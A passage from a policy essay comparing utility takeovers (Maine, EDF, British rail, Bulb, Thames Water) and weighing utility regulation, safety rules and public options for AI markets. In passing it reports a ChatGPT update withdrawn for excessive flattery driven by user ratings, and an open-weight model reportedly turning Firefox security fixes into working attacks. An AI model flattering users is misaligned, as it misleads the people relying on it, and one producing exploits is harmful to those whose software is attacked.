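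Money on that scale surely helped the utilities, but it probably does not explain the whole margin. Bangor Daily News' *Maine voters reject utility takeover after heavy spending from CMP and Versant* (2023) notes that Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, opposed the plan and had vetoed a similar bill in 2021. One poll found Democrats evenly split, and labor and environmental groups also disagreed with one another. On the same day, voters chose to ban foreign governments, and companies in which those governments hold large stakes, from spending on referendums, so they were not simply siding with the utilities.

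### France buys out EDF's shareholders

France was in a much stronger position when it set out to own all of EDF, the national electricity company it had created in 1946, because it already held about 84% of the shares. In July 2022 the government offered €12 a share for the rest, or about €9.7 billion in total, including bonds that could be converted into shares. The offer was 53% above the last share price before the government announced its plan, but small investors had paid €32 when EDF was listed in 2005.

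The government wanted EDF to build at least six new nuclear reactors, which would take more than a decade to earn anything. EDF was too weak financially to raise the money from private investors. It had shut down many of its reactors in 2022 for maintenance or because of corrosion in their pipes, and it ended the year with a loss of €17.9 billion and net debt of €64.5 billion. Ministers also argued that after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the state needed full control of the country's electricity supply.

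Minority shareholders, many of them current or former employees, objected that the state itself had pushed the share price down. Early in 2022, the government had held down household bills by making EDF sell more electricity to its competitors at about €46 per megawatt-hour, far below the market price. EDF had already sold most of that year's output, so it had to buy electricity back at market prices to comply. The company estimated the loss at about €8.3 billion and demanded compensation from the state.

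This objection has some force, because a 53% premium is less generous when the buyer helped to lower the share price. New York had done much the same to its private subway companies. But corrosion in the reactors would have hurt the share price anyway, and shareholders bought knowing that the state controlled the company and might use it to keep bills low. An independent expert judged the offer fair, and a Paris court rejected the shareholders' challenges in May 2023.

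French law lets an owner with 90% of a company's shares and votes force the remaining shareholders to sell, so the state needed only another six percentage points. It passed the threshold and completed the purchase on June 8, 2023, less than a year after announcing it. The €9.7 billion price bought out only a small minority, whereas a government that started with no shares would have had to pay for the whole company.

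### British train contracts run out

Britain is taking over its passenger train operators for almost nothing. When it privatized the railways in the 1990s, it split the tracks, trains and train services among separate companies. The tracks later returned to public ownership. Most of the trains belong to leasing companies, which rent them to the operators. An operator therefore owns little except a contract to run services for a set number of years. When the contract ends, the staff and train leases pass to a public operator, and the government has nothing large to buy. Glasgow's tramway company, by contrast, could keep its cars and horses when its lease ended.

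The government was also already carrying most of the financial risk. When passenger numbers fell sharply in 2020, it began to collect the fare revenue, cover the operators' costs and pay them a fee. An act passed in November 2024 made public operation the default when a contract ends, and the first transfer under it took place in May 2025. Scotland and Wales had already brought their main operators into public hands.

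By October 2026, 10 of the 14 train operators under contract to the national government were public, according to the Department for Transport's *Transfer of Chiltern Railways’ services into public ownership* (2026). Avanti West Coast, which runs trains from London to Manchester and Glasgow, will follow in March 2027, when its contract expires. Hutchinson's *All Bedford train services set for public ownership from May 2027* (2026) reports that East Midlands Railway will transfer on May 30, 2027. The government plans to combine the operators and the tracks in a single public body, Great British Railways.

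A cheap takeover also changes less. The government expected to save up to £150 million a year in fees to private operators, a small sum compared with the billions it spends on the railways, and it still has to rent the trains. In November 2026 the Department for Transport announced more than 700,000 extra seats a week on publicly owned services from the following month. That is the government's own figure, and it does not separate out the seats that private operators would have added. Avanti's managing director, for example, said the company was already running more services than ever.

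### Insolvency and Bulb Energy

Schneier and Sanders want the government to nationalize AI companies if investors abandon them, so the British rules for failing utilities are especially relevant. An ordinary insolvency administrator tries to recover as much money as possible for creditors and can close the business to do so, which would be disastrous for a water company. Under special administration, a court appoints an administrator whose main duty is to keep the service running while looking for a buyer or restructuring the company. The government usually lends the money for this and gains a great deal of control, but the arrangement is temporary, and the company often ends up with another private owner.

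The government first used the procedure for an energy supplier in November 2021, when Bulb Energy failed. Bulb sold gas and electricity to about 1.6 million households. Wholesale prices had risen far above what the regulator allowed suppliers to charge, and Bulb had not bought enough energy in advance. The regulator normally moves a failed supplier's customers to a competitor, but Bulb had too many for anyone to take them at short notice.

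Bulb's customers kept their supply, and its shareholders lost their investment. Taxpayers took on the risk of further price increases, because the Treasury did not let the administrators buy energy in advance. In November 2022 official forecasters expected the rescue to cost £6.5 billion. Octopus Energy took over the customers that December with government support, and wholesale prices then fell. By March 2023 the National Audit Office put the likely final cost at about £246 million. The government got most of its money back largely because energy became cheaper, and it could have lost billions if prices had risen. It intended to recover any remaining loss through energy bills, so customers of suppliers that had not failed would pay for it.

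### Thames Water

Thames Water, Britain's largest water company, has 16 million customers and about £21 billion of debt, and has been close to insolvency for more than two years. In 2024 its shareholders refused to invest more and abandoned their investment, which left its lenders as the owners in practice. A parliamentary committee says the company is in a "doom loop", in which fines for poor service leave it with less money to improve. The committee expects more than £900 million in penalties over five years.

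The main lenders formed a consortium called London & Valley Water, which includes the investment firms Apollo and Elliott. In March 2026 it offered to put in £3.35 billion of equity, cancel part of the debt and take over the company. In exchange it wanted the regulator, Ofwat, to relax some standards and penalties. In June the environment secretary, Emma Reynolds, objected that customers might bear an "undue cost" and that the plan would delay some investments by up to a decade (Defra, *Environment Secretary of State's letter to Ofwat*, 2026).

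Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, seemed ready to put Thames Water into special administration. Armstrong (2026), in *Burnham risks £2bn bill in Thames Water special administration*, reported that the company would need another £2 billion if the government rejected the lenders' deal, and its chief executive said taxpayers would have to provide the money. Parliament's EFRA Committee still favored special administration. Its *Reject Thames Water investors* (2026) argued that a later sale might offset the cost to the government, and that handing the company to its lenders would reward people who wanted a quick profit.

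But the government hesitated, partly because it was unsure it could act. The law allows special administration for serious failures of service as well as for insolvency. The committee found the wording so vague that only insolvency was a credible trigger, and ministers said Thames was not yet insolvent. Officials also said a duty to get the best return for creditors could make a takeover expensive. Good Law Project's *Thames Water* (2026) disputes both points, and no court has settled the question. The group, which campaigns for special administration, argues that Thames has been in breach of its licence for more than two years and survives only because Ofwat accepted its recovery plan. It says Ofwat could make the company insolvent immediately by rejecting the plan, and the law would then put proper water and sewage services ahead of creditors' returns.

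By mid-November the government had shelved special administration, according to Mortimer (2026), in *Zack Polanski Attacks Labour’s Water Industry Links*. On December 1 the company's board recommended an improved offer from the lenders to Ofwat, which had not yet decided. Wraight (2026), in *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat*, gives the terms. The lenders would

- put in £3.5 billion of equity and up to £6.55 billion of new loans;
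- cancel £6.4 billion, or about 40%, of the senior debt and about £1 billion of lower-ranking debt;
- pay all outstanding Ofwat fines without recovering the money from customers;
- take no dividends until at least April 2035, unless the company returned to the stock market first.

Thames Water's creditors also offered the government a golden share, which would let ministers enforce the new owners' promises. Reuters' *Thames Water’s creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026) describes the offer as part of an effort to avoid public ownership.

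The two outcomes would distribute the losses differently.

| | Lenders' plan | Special administration |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Investment lost | Investment lost |
| Senior lenders | About 40% of debt canceled, but ownership of the company in return | Loss dependent on the sale price |
| Taxpayers | No immediate payment | Perhaps £2 billion at first, with repayment dependent on a sale |
| Customers | Cost of any concessions from Ofwat | Risk of higher bills if a sale does not repay the government |

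Customers could lose under either plan. The lenders say bills would stay close to the path Ofwat has set, but they want to spend £0.6 billion more by 2030 than Ofwat has allowed. Their plan also depends on changes to Ofwat's rulings. If the government used special administration and could not recover its loans from a sale, a 2025 law would let it charge the shortfall to water companies, which could pass it on to their customers.

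Special administration could also lead to permanent public ownership. In the autumn Burnham promised to repeal a ban on public ownership of water companies. Gopal (2026), in *The Lead Untangles*, reports that the environment department had put the cost of nationalizing the whole industry at about £100 billion, while the think tank Common Wealth estimated compensation for Thames alone at between zero and £4 billion. The larger figure comes from the companies' regulatory capital value, the British version of the rate base, which is meant to approximate their total debt and equity. It is a poor guide to the price of a failing company. Thames's lenders have offered to write off more than £7 billion of its debt, so they evidently do not think the business is worth what it owes.

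### Who could afford to wait

The consequences of failing to agree explain much of the difference between these cases. While Boulder and Xcel fought, Xcel kept its customers and the city paid for lawyers and engineers, so delay favored the company. A British train operator that refuses to cooperate still loses its contract on a known date. EDF's minority shareholders could turn down €12 a share, but they would then have owned a small part of a company whose majority owner had already shown it would sacrifice profits to keep bills low.

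Both sides at Thames have had reason to avoid a breakdown, in which the government would have to find money at once and the lenders could lose more than they have offered to give up. The lenders improved their offer after ministers criticized the first one and Burnham appeared ready to take control. The threat of public takeover may therefore have produced concessions without a takeover, as in Boulder.

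The timing of the valuation also mattered. France announced a price and had the money to pay it. Boulder and Maine could learn the price only after a long legal process. Boulder had also limited its own borrowing, so a high valuation could have ended the project even if the city won in court. American law can work differently. Under Wisconsin's 1907 law, the state commission set the price, although a town still had to find the money.

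## Regulating AI companies as utilities

Utility regulation would leave AI companies with their private owners, so a government could avoid the disputes over price that hampered Boulder and Maine. It would need a different justification, though, because commissions mostly regulated companies whose customers had no other supplier. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) argues that AI is moving toward the same lack of choice. According to the paper, a few firms control most of what AI depends on and can use this position against the businesses they supply. It argues that antitrust lawsuits are too slow to prevent this and that the industry's structure is stable enough for lawmakers to write rules now.

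### Concentration from chips to applications

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the AI industry into four layers: the chips that do the computing, the cloud companies that rent out computers in large data centers, the developers that train models on those computers, and the applications, such as ChatGPT, that bring the models to customers.

The chip layer is the most concentrated part of the AI industry. Nvidia's share of the market for AI processors has been estimated at 80% to 95%. Nvidia designs its chips, but TSMC of Taiwan makes them. TSMC had 58.5% of the world's contract chip manufacturing in 2022. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the smallest chips, and each machine costs up to $200 million. In a shortage, such suppliers decide which customers go without. In 2021, TSMC filled Apple's orders ahead of orders for PC and networking chips.

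Three companies dominate cloud computing. Amazon has more than 30% of the market, Microsoft about 20% and Google somewhat less. New rivals face enormous construction costs, and customers find it hard to leave because they may have to rewrite software, hire new specialists and pay "egress fees" to take out their own data. Some businesses said that even a 20% discount would not persuade them to switch, so their current supplier could overcharge them.

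The argument for regulating AI models as utilities is partly a forecast. Training is expensive and good data is scarce. Narechania also argued in 2022 that a popular model's lead could become permanent, because the first company in a market uses its customers' questions and reactions to improve its model, which attracts more customers.

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra found economies of scale, because a developer can spread the cost of training over any number of users, and economies of scope, because one general model can do many jobs. If separate models for law, programming and translation would each cost $500 million to train, and one model that does all three would cost $1 billion, a company selling in all three markets would save $500 million by training the single model. Korinek and Vipra saw fierce competition among the leading developers,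 but they worried that the market could tip, meaning that a small lead would grow until one company had nearly all the customers.

Many companies compete in applications. Narechania and Sitaraman point out, however, that most of them depend on the concentrated layers below.

### When a supplier is also a competitor

A start-up that sells software to lawyers may rent its model from a developer such as OpenAI. If the developer launches its own legal product, it can charge the start-up more, give its own product the newest model first or copy the start-up's best features. Investors who expect this may not fund the start-up. Narechania and Sitaraman cite an example of copying from Amazon's cloud business, which launched a database service in 2019 to compete with MongoDB, an open-source product. Microsoft, which supplies search results to smaller search engines, threatened in 2023 to cut off those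 that used its data for their own AI tools.

Most of Narechania and Sitaraman's evidence of harm comes from older markets. They predict that companies will behave the same way in the market for AI models. Owning several layers of the AI supply chain can also increase competition. Google, Amazon and Microsoft, for example, have designed their own AI chips, partly to depend less on Nvidia. Because the benefits of such integration are uncertain, Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that regulators could hold off on separating chips from cloud computing.

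They doubt that antitrust law can deal with abuses by companies that own several layers. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against internet providers that bought wholesale lines from AT&T. The providers said AT&T charged them so much, and its own retail customers so little, that they could not compete. The court held that AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to them at all, and therefore no duty to sell on fair terms. A regulator could impose that duty in advance and on every company at once.

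In AI, structural separation could stop a cloud company from owning a model developer. A nondiscrimination rule could require a developer to offer rivals the same models on the same terms as its own applications. Interoperability rules could make it easier to switch cloud providers, and price rules could limit what cloud companies or developers charge. Narechania and Sitaraman also mention licensing the users of powerful systems, so that only trained people can use them. They acknowledge that such licensing could make it harder for new companies to enter the market.

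### The case that models are not a natural monopoly

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, dispute the claims that AI models are a natural monopoly. They agree that chips and cloud computing look more concentrated, but set those markets and vertical integration aside. A reader could therefore accept their argument and still want to regulate Amazon's cloud business.

They mainly argue that training costs do not keep rivals out for long. They cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves about every eight months, while the cost of the largest training runs doubles in the same time. If a leading model costs $1 billion today, a follower could match it in 16 months for $250 million, but training a new leading model would then cost $4 billion.

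Followers also benefit because extra computation brings diminishing returns. In a 2020 paper that Goldstein and Salib cite, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's prediction error falls roughly as the 0.05 power of training computation. Ten times as much computation cuts the error by only about 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times as much. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power can therefore come close on this measure, although a small difference in error may still determine whether a model can finish a difficult job.

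Goldstein and Salib add that training is cheap compared with the size of the market. They put the cost of training a leading model at about $1 billion and the yearly cost of running it for customers at perhaps $5 billion, against revenue of more than $10 billion. This still meets the standard definition of a natural monopoly, because one company could serve all the customers for $6 billion, while two companies sharing them would spend $7 billion. But the second company adds only 17% to the total cost, compared with 75% in the example of the city with two water companies.

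The result changes if research counts as a fixed cost. Suppose each company also spends $10 billion a year on experiments. One company then spends $16 billion and two spend a combined $27 billion, or 69% more. Goldstein and Salib would reply that the second company's research is not wasted, because even leading experts disagree about which approach will work. That is a good argument for having several developers, but making it means conceding that competing at the frontier costs far more than one training run.

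One objection to Narechania's argument about user data is that developers have changed how they improve models. Until late 2024, they mostly trained models to predict ever more human-written text. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics question, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Progress then depends more on engineers who can design good problems than on having many customers. User feedback can even make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made it excessively flattering, partly because the company had relied too much on users' ratings.

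Their last argument, that price regulation can discourage investment, would apply even if AI were a natural monopoly. A company invests in a better model because it expects to profit before others catch up. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $400 million a month until a competitor matches it. With a three-month lead, the company earns $1.2 billion, which is more than the model cost. If a price rule cuts those earnings by a quarter, the company earns only $900 million and the model is not worth building.

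However, the company would also lose money if its lead shrank to two months. Fast followers protect customers from high prices, but they can remove the reward for innovation. Goldstein and Salib think today's mix of a few leaders and many followers may be close to ideal. They rely on a 2005 study in which the economists Philippe Aghion, Peter Howitt and three colleagues found that innovation in British industry was highest at a moderate level of competition. We can't infer from that finding how many months of profit an AI developer needs.

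### How close the followers are

The best test of the followers is how quickly open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, match the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on a general index and found the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out in November.

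Other estimates depend on what the researchers measured. Epoch AI uses its own index of capabilities, Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks models can complete, and the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
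| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8–10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The private tests may show larger gaps because developers cannot tune their models to questions they have never seen. Raschka notes that closed developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

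Goldstein and Salib's best-known example was weaker than they suggest. They describe DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024, which cost just over $5 million to train, as slightly behind OpenAI's best. According to the web page *How far behind is open-source AI?*, it was nearly ten months behind the best closed models, the widest gap on record. The gap has since fallen to between two and three and a half months, according to the same page, so their general argument is now stronger.

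Leading developers may earn a lot from even a short lead over open models. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. A company defending its network against a new attack may be unable to wait six months for a cheaper model. But it can choose among closed developers, of which Interconnects counts four substantial ones. Competition among them probably limits prices for the hardest tasks more than open models do.

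Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, provides evidence for both sides. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations of training computation, and outside estimates were usually too high. The importance of algorithms helps followers, who can copy a published method more easily than they can pay for a large data center. But Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company that can run more experiments may find the better algorithms first and keep them secret.

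The evidence on user data favors Goldstein and Salib. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), compared open-weight models that were equally good at predicting text, the skill they learn in the first stage of training. The capabilities of these models rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall. Roughly half of the progress therefore seems to come from later training and other improvements, while the other half relies mainly on general text that a new company can also obtain. However, another feedback loop could replace the one Narechania described. A developer can use its best unreleased model to help build the next one, and its rivals cannot buy access to that model.

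In late 2026, the claim of natural monopoly is weak for models but remains much stronger for chips and cloud computing, which open-weight models also need. A hospital can download Kimi for free, but to serve thousands of doctors it still has to buy chips or rent them from a cloud company. This dependence on hardware is Narechania and Sitaraman's best reply to people who expect open models to solve the problem. They add that some "open" models come with restrictions. For example, the license for Llama 3.1 required any service with more than 700 million users to get Meta's permission.

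### A rate case for a model

A commission regulating the price of a model would first have to choose a unit of service. Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text about four characters long in OpenAI's systems, with separate prices for the text a customer sends and the text the model produces. A token from a better model is worth more, whereas a kilowatt-hour is the same from any power station. Models also use different numbers of tokens for the same job. A job that takes one model 20,000 tokens at $10 per million costs 20 cents, but it costs 30 cents on a model that uses 60,000 tokens at $5 per million. If the commission capped the price per token, a developer could raise its revenue by making its model's answers longer.

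The commission could instead set a price per completed task, but it would have to decide what counts as completed and how well each task was done. No single measure of quality would be enough. Kaplan points out, for instance, that a model's skill at predicting text does not reflect what it learns from reinforcement learning, including much of its programming and science.

The rate base is just as difficult to set. Suppose a company tries four research projects at $1 billion each, and only one produces a useful model. If the commission counts only the successful project, the company earns $100 million a year at a 10% return but loses the $3 billion it spent on the others. If the commission counts all four, customers pay for the failures, and the company has less reason to stop a bad project early.

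Regulation would also give a developer a reason to build its own data centers instead of renting them. The usual rate formula allows a return on data centers the company owns but not on rent, which counts as an operating cost. Averch and Johnson described this bias toward capital, and here it would encourage the vertical integration that Narechania and Sitaraman want to limit.

The commission would also have to decide how long a model lasts. Suppose training costs $1.2 billion, running the model costs $2 billion a year, customers use 500 trillion tokens a year and the allowed return is 10%. The table excludes taxes and, for simplicity, applies the return to the full cost of training.

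| Assumed useful life | 4 years | 1 year | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 1 year | 1 year | 6 months |
| Running costs | $2.00 billion | $2.00 billion | $1.00 billion |
| Depreciation | $0.30 billion | $1.20 billion | $1.20 billion |
| Return | $0.12 billion | $0.12 billion | $0.06 billion |
| Total | $2.42 billion | $3.32 billion | $2.26 billion |
| Price per million tokens | $4.84 | $6.64 | $9.04 |

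Assuming a shorter life for the model nearly doubles the price. If the commission chooses four years and a better model appears after six months, customers will have paid only $150 million of the model's $1.2 billion cost. Under a rule like Wisconsin's, which counted only property that was "actually used and useful", the company would then lose the remaining $1.05 billion. If the commission chooses six months and customers keep using the model for two years, they will have paid too much at the start.

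Price regulation would also achieve little if competition had already removed most of the profit. Goldstein and Salib imagine four AI companies in 2045 that each take in $10 trillion a year but keep only 1% of it as profit. Removing all of that profit would lower prices by 1%.

A rate case for cloud computing would be easier. The commission could set an hourly price for each type of chip, which customers could compare across suppliers. The rate base would consist of buildings and equipment that usually last several years. Narechania and Sitaraman also cite a 30% profit margin in cloud computing, so there may be more profit for regulation to pass on to customers.

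### When a proceeding takes a year

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that this horizon had reached up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of tasks and was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year.

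If that continued, a commission might open a case about a model that can handle 27 hours of work and decide it when the best models can handle 270 hours, almost seven working weeks. Mozilla's analysis of METR's data gives a longer doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, but even at that rate the horizon would grow four- to fivefold in a year. METR's tasks are mostly software work, so other abilities may improve at different speeds.

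Prices can change as quickly. OpenAI's o3 model cost $10 per million input tokens when it came out in April 2025 (Goldstein and Salib date this to January). In August, the more capable GPT-5 cost $1.25. A maximum price based on o3's costs would have been useless within four months, like Cleveland's $3 maximum for gas in the 1860s. A commission could lower the maximum automatically every month, but it would have to guess how fast costs would fall. If it set the maximum too low, AI companies would have the same problem that streetcar companies had with the nickel fare.

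A year would also be fast by historical standards. The FCC took about six years to approve MCI's first microwave link and seven to rule on the Hush-A-Phone. An AI company could make most cases irrelevant by withdrawing the model and releasing another. If the commission's order also covered all future models, it would set prices for products nobody had examined.

Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the technology changes quickly but the industry's structure does not. They also warn against waiting, because companies gain political power to resist regulation as they grow. This argument works well for some rules. A duty to treat customers equally still applies when a new model appears, and the positions of chip and cloud companies change more slowly than the ranking of models. But the argument does not help a commission set the price of a model, because the price depends on costs and quality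 that will have changed by the time the commission decides.

### Safety regulation has a different purpose

Utility commissions usually wanted companies to provide more service at lower prices, but a safety agency may want a company to delay a model or refuse to sell it to some people. Competition can make price regulation unnecessary, but it can also make safety regulation more urgent because companies that fear losing customers may skip tests. Goldstein and Salib oppose utility regulation for AI but support government action against dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons.

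In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for a slowdown, arguing that commercial competition could make AI's dangers worse and that safety work needed time to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and allow evaluators inside their companies. The government could block dangerous training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These principles would not limit profits or require a company to serve anyone.

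Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) had agreed that competition could be dangerous but asked whether the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down.

This suspicion has some historical basis, since Samuel Insull and Theodore Vail both welcomed regulation that protected their companies from competition. Kahn's warning that regulators come to depend on existing companies applies to safety agencies too, especially if only those companies' engineers understand the models. But Insull asked for exclusive territories, and Amodei's proposals include nothing similar. His proposals are more likely to favor large companies indirectly, through the cost of testing.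 If testing a model costs $50 million, that is 0.5% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and half for one that takes in $100 million. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by applying the rules only to the most capable models.

Economic and safety aims conflict most over open-weight models. Because anyone can run these models, they hold down prices, but their developers cannot stop misuse. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a report that one such model, GLM 5.3, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban might have improved safety, but it would have removed much of the competition that makes price regulation unnecessary.

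A waiting period could also affect competition. If a 60- to 90-day wait delayed each model's release by the full period, it would eliminate most of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured, unless open-weight developers had to wait too. The effect would probably be smaller, because Amodei's proposal would delay a model's use in research but not necessarily its sale.

### Access rules without price control

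Some of the duties that governments placed on railroads and telephone companies do not require a regulator to know what a service should cost. Governments could require an AI developer to publish its prices, charge similar customers the same amount, give outside companies new models at the same time as its own applications, and warn those companies before withdrawing an old model. They could also require the developer to keep customers' data away from employees who build competing products, and require cloud companies to let customers take out their data without a penalty. These rules would still make sense after the next model appeared.

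Equal prices alone would not always protect a competitor. Suppose a developer charges every application, including its own, $10 per user each month for access to its model. A rival spends another $4 per user on its application, so it must charge at least $14 to break even. The developer also spends $4 on its application but sells it for $12. In the developer's accounts, the application loses $2 per user. But if running the model costs only $3, the company as a whole makes $5 per user, and the rival goes out of business.

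A regulator could prevent this by requiring the developer's retail price to cover the $10 access charge plus its application's other costs. The developer could comply by raising its retail price to $14 or lowering the access charge to $8, and the regulator would not have to decide which was right. The regulator would have to check the application's costs, but not the model's value or useful life. The rule would not stop the developer from charging everyone too much. To prevent that, customers would have to rely on competition between models, which is currently strong, or on price control, which would be more practical for cloud computing.

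A duty to serve everyone would also need a safety exception, which a company could abuse to exclude competitors. AT&T did something similar when it banned outside equipment, claiming to protect the network. The FCC eventually replaced AT&T's restrictions with published technical standards. An AI regulator could likewise let developers refuse dangerous uses under published rules that also applied to their own products, and let rejected customers appeal.

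Structural separation would reduce the need for this supervision, because a supplier that does not compete with its customers has less reason to mistreat them. But the boundary between a model and an application is less clear than the one between local and long-distance telephone service was in 1984, since a model that can search the web, write programs and complete a week's work needs little additional software. A rule separating them might stop a developer from improving its own model. Cloud computing and model development are easier to separate, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already rent much of their computing power from others. But Google does both, so separation would break up one of the few companies that can compete with Nvidia in chips and with OpenAI in models.

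## Public AI models and computing

A government can also put pressure on AI companies by competing with them, as San Francisco did when it opened its own streetcar line. A public option for AI could consist of

- public computing: data centers that a public body controls and opens to researchers, small companies or government agencies;
- public data: collections of text, images or records that any developer may use for training;
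- public models, which a public body trains and publishes;
- a public service that runs models for users, including open-weight models that a private company trained.

Suppose a government has €100 million for AI chips. If it gives the money to a cloud company as a subsidy, the company owns the chips, picks the customers and sets the price. If the government buys the chips itself, it makes those decisions, but it also bears the loss if few people use the chips. A public service also adds a supplier that has no shareholders to pay. Public data and models help every developer, whereas a grant to one company gives it an advantage over its rivals.

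The Public AI Network (2024), which campaigns for public AI, calls an AI system public only if everyone can use it free or at cost, the public has ultimate control over it, and lasting funding keeps private owners from taking it over. Most open-weight models fail this test. Anyone can download Kimi, for example, but its developer alone decides whether to publish the next version.

### The case for public AI

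In September 2024 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator published *The National Security Case for Public AI*, in which Sitaraman and Pascal propose that the US government build data centers, organize public data, train models and hire many more AI specialists. Private companies would still operate, but under utility-style rules.

Much of their argument concerns dependence. A government with only one possible supplier cannot easily refuse a higher price, and the supplier's owner may disagree with the government's policies. They cite Elon Musk, who acknowledged in 2023 that he had withheld Starlink satellite service to thwart a Ukrainian attack. Public AI would help even if only government agencies could use it, because an agency that can do a job itself can turn down a bad offer. If its own staff could build a system for $30 million, a contractor would struggle to charge $50 million for it.

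People who build AI systems are better at judging them. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) argues that running a model gives a public body practical experience that it cannot get from writing even strict rules. That experience would partly address Kahn's worry about regulators who depend on the companies they oversee.

A public model would also let researchers study the service itself as well as its parameters. They often cannot see inside private models, and companies reveal little about how they filter users' requests. The Public AI Network adds that public computing and data could save a start-up millions of dollars. It also expects a public option to set a minimum standard of quality at a dependable price, so businesses could build on AI without fearing a sudden increase.

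### Objections on talent, cost and suppliers

Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure and used to work in government supercomputing, answered Sitaraman and Pascal almost line by line in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He considers staff the biggest obstacle. Sitaraman and Pascal hope to hire "more affordable" people who believe in the mission, but anyone who can build a leading model can get a very well-paid job elsewhere. Lockwood writes that the government would have to pay its AI experts more than the president's $400,000 salary to compete. He thinks slow decisions and secure jobs for poor performers would drive many of them away even at that pay.

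Swiss public universities and a public computing center found the people to train Apertus, the country's public model. But Apertus is not a frontier model, and academics may accept lower pay for work they can publish. A government that wanted to match OpenAI would have to recruit from it and similar companies.

Lockwood also thinks that training frontier models in parallel with the companies would be too expensive, "even by government standards". Sitaraman and Pascal point to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, which were also expensive. Lockwood replies that no private market existed for nuclear weapons or moon landings. In AI, the government would bid against the companies for chips and engineers. This is a strong objection to a public frontier model but a much weaker one to public data or a service that runs existing models.

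The two sides disagree less about private suppliers than they seem to. Sitaraman and Pascal object that federal AI projects run on private clouds. Lockwood answers that the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation have worked with contractors for decades to build national supercomputers, and that much of the industry's software is already open-source. A government can buy chips from Nvidia and pay a contractor to run them while still deciding who may use them and at what price. Ontario's public power system began similarly, with electricity from a private company at Niagara. Because the government would still need Nvidia's chips, public computing reduces dependence on cloud companies more than on chipmakers.

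Finally, Lockwood asks what would happen to public data centers when Congress fails to pass a budget. If a cluster of 10,000 chips worth $2 an hour each stood idle for 43 days, the length of the federal shutdown in the fall of 2025, about $20.6 million of computing time would be lost. Congress could reduce this risk by funding the data center several years in advance, or by letting it cover its expenses with user fees, as the TVA does.

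### What exists in late 2026

Switzerland's two federal technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing center released the AI model Apertus in September 2025. They published its training data and methods as well as its parameters. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the initiative behind the model received more than 10 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour) on Alps, a public supercomputer. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, this computing time would be worth about $30 million, or 3% of Goldstein and Salib's estimate of the cost of training a leading model.

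An updated version, Apertus 1.5, followed in July 2026 and can process images and audio. The larger of its two models has 70 billion parameters, and its developers have trained it on 17 trillion tokens, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 7 × 10^24 operations. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26, which is about 14 times as much. Since Apertus is so far behind those models, the size of the final training run probably explains only part of the gap. Better data, better methods and far more experiments must explain much of the rest.

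*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus has been downloaded more than four million times, but the project knows of only about 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino is adopting Apertus to translate administrative documents. Its migration office benefits most, because it handles sensitive papers in several languages. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, has not used Apertus for clients because even version 1.5 strays from its sources more often than commercial models do. An engineer at Artificialy, a company that likes and uses Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

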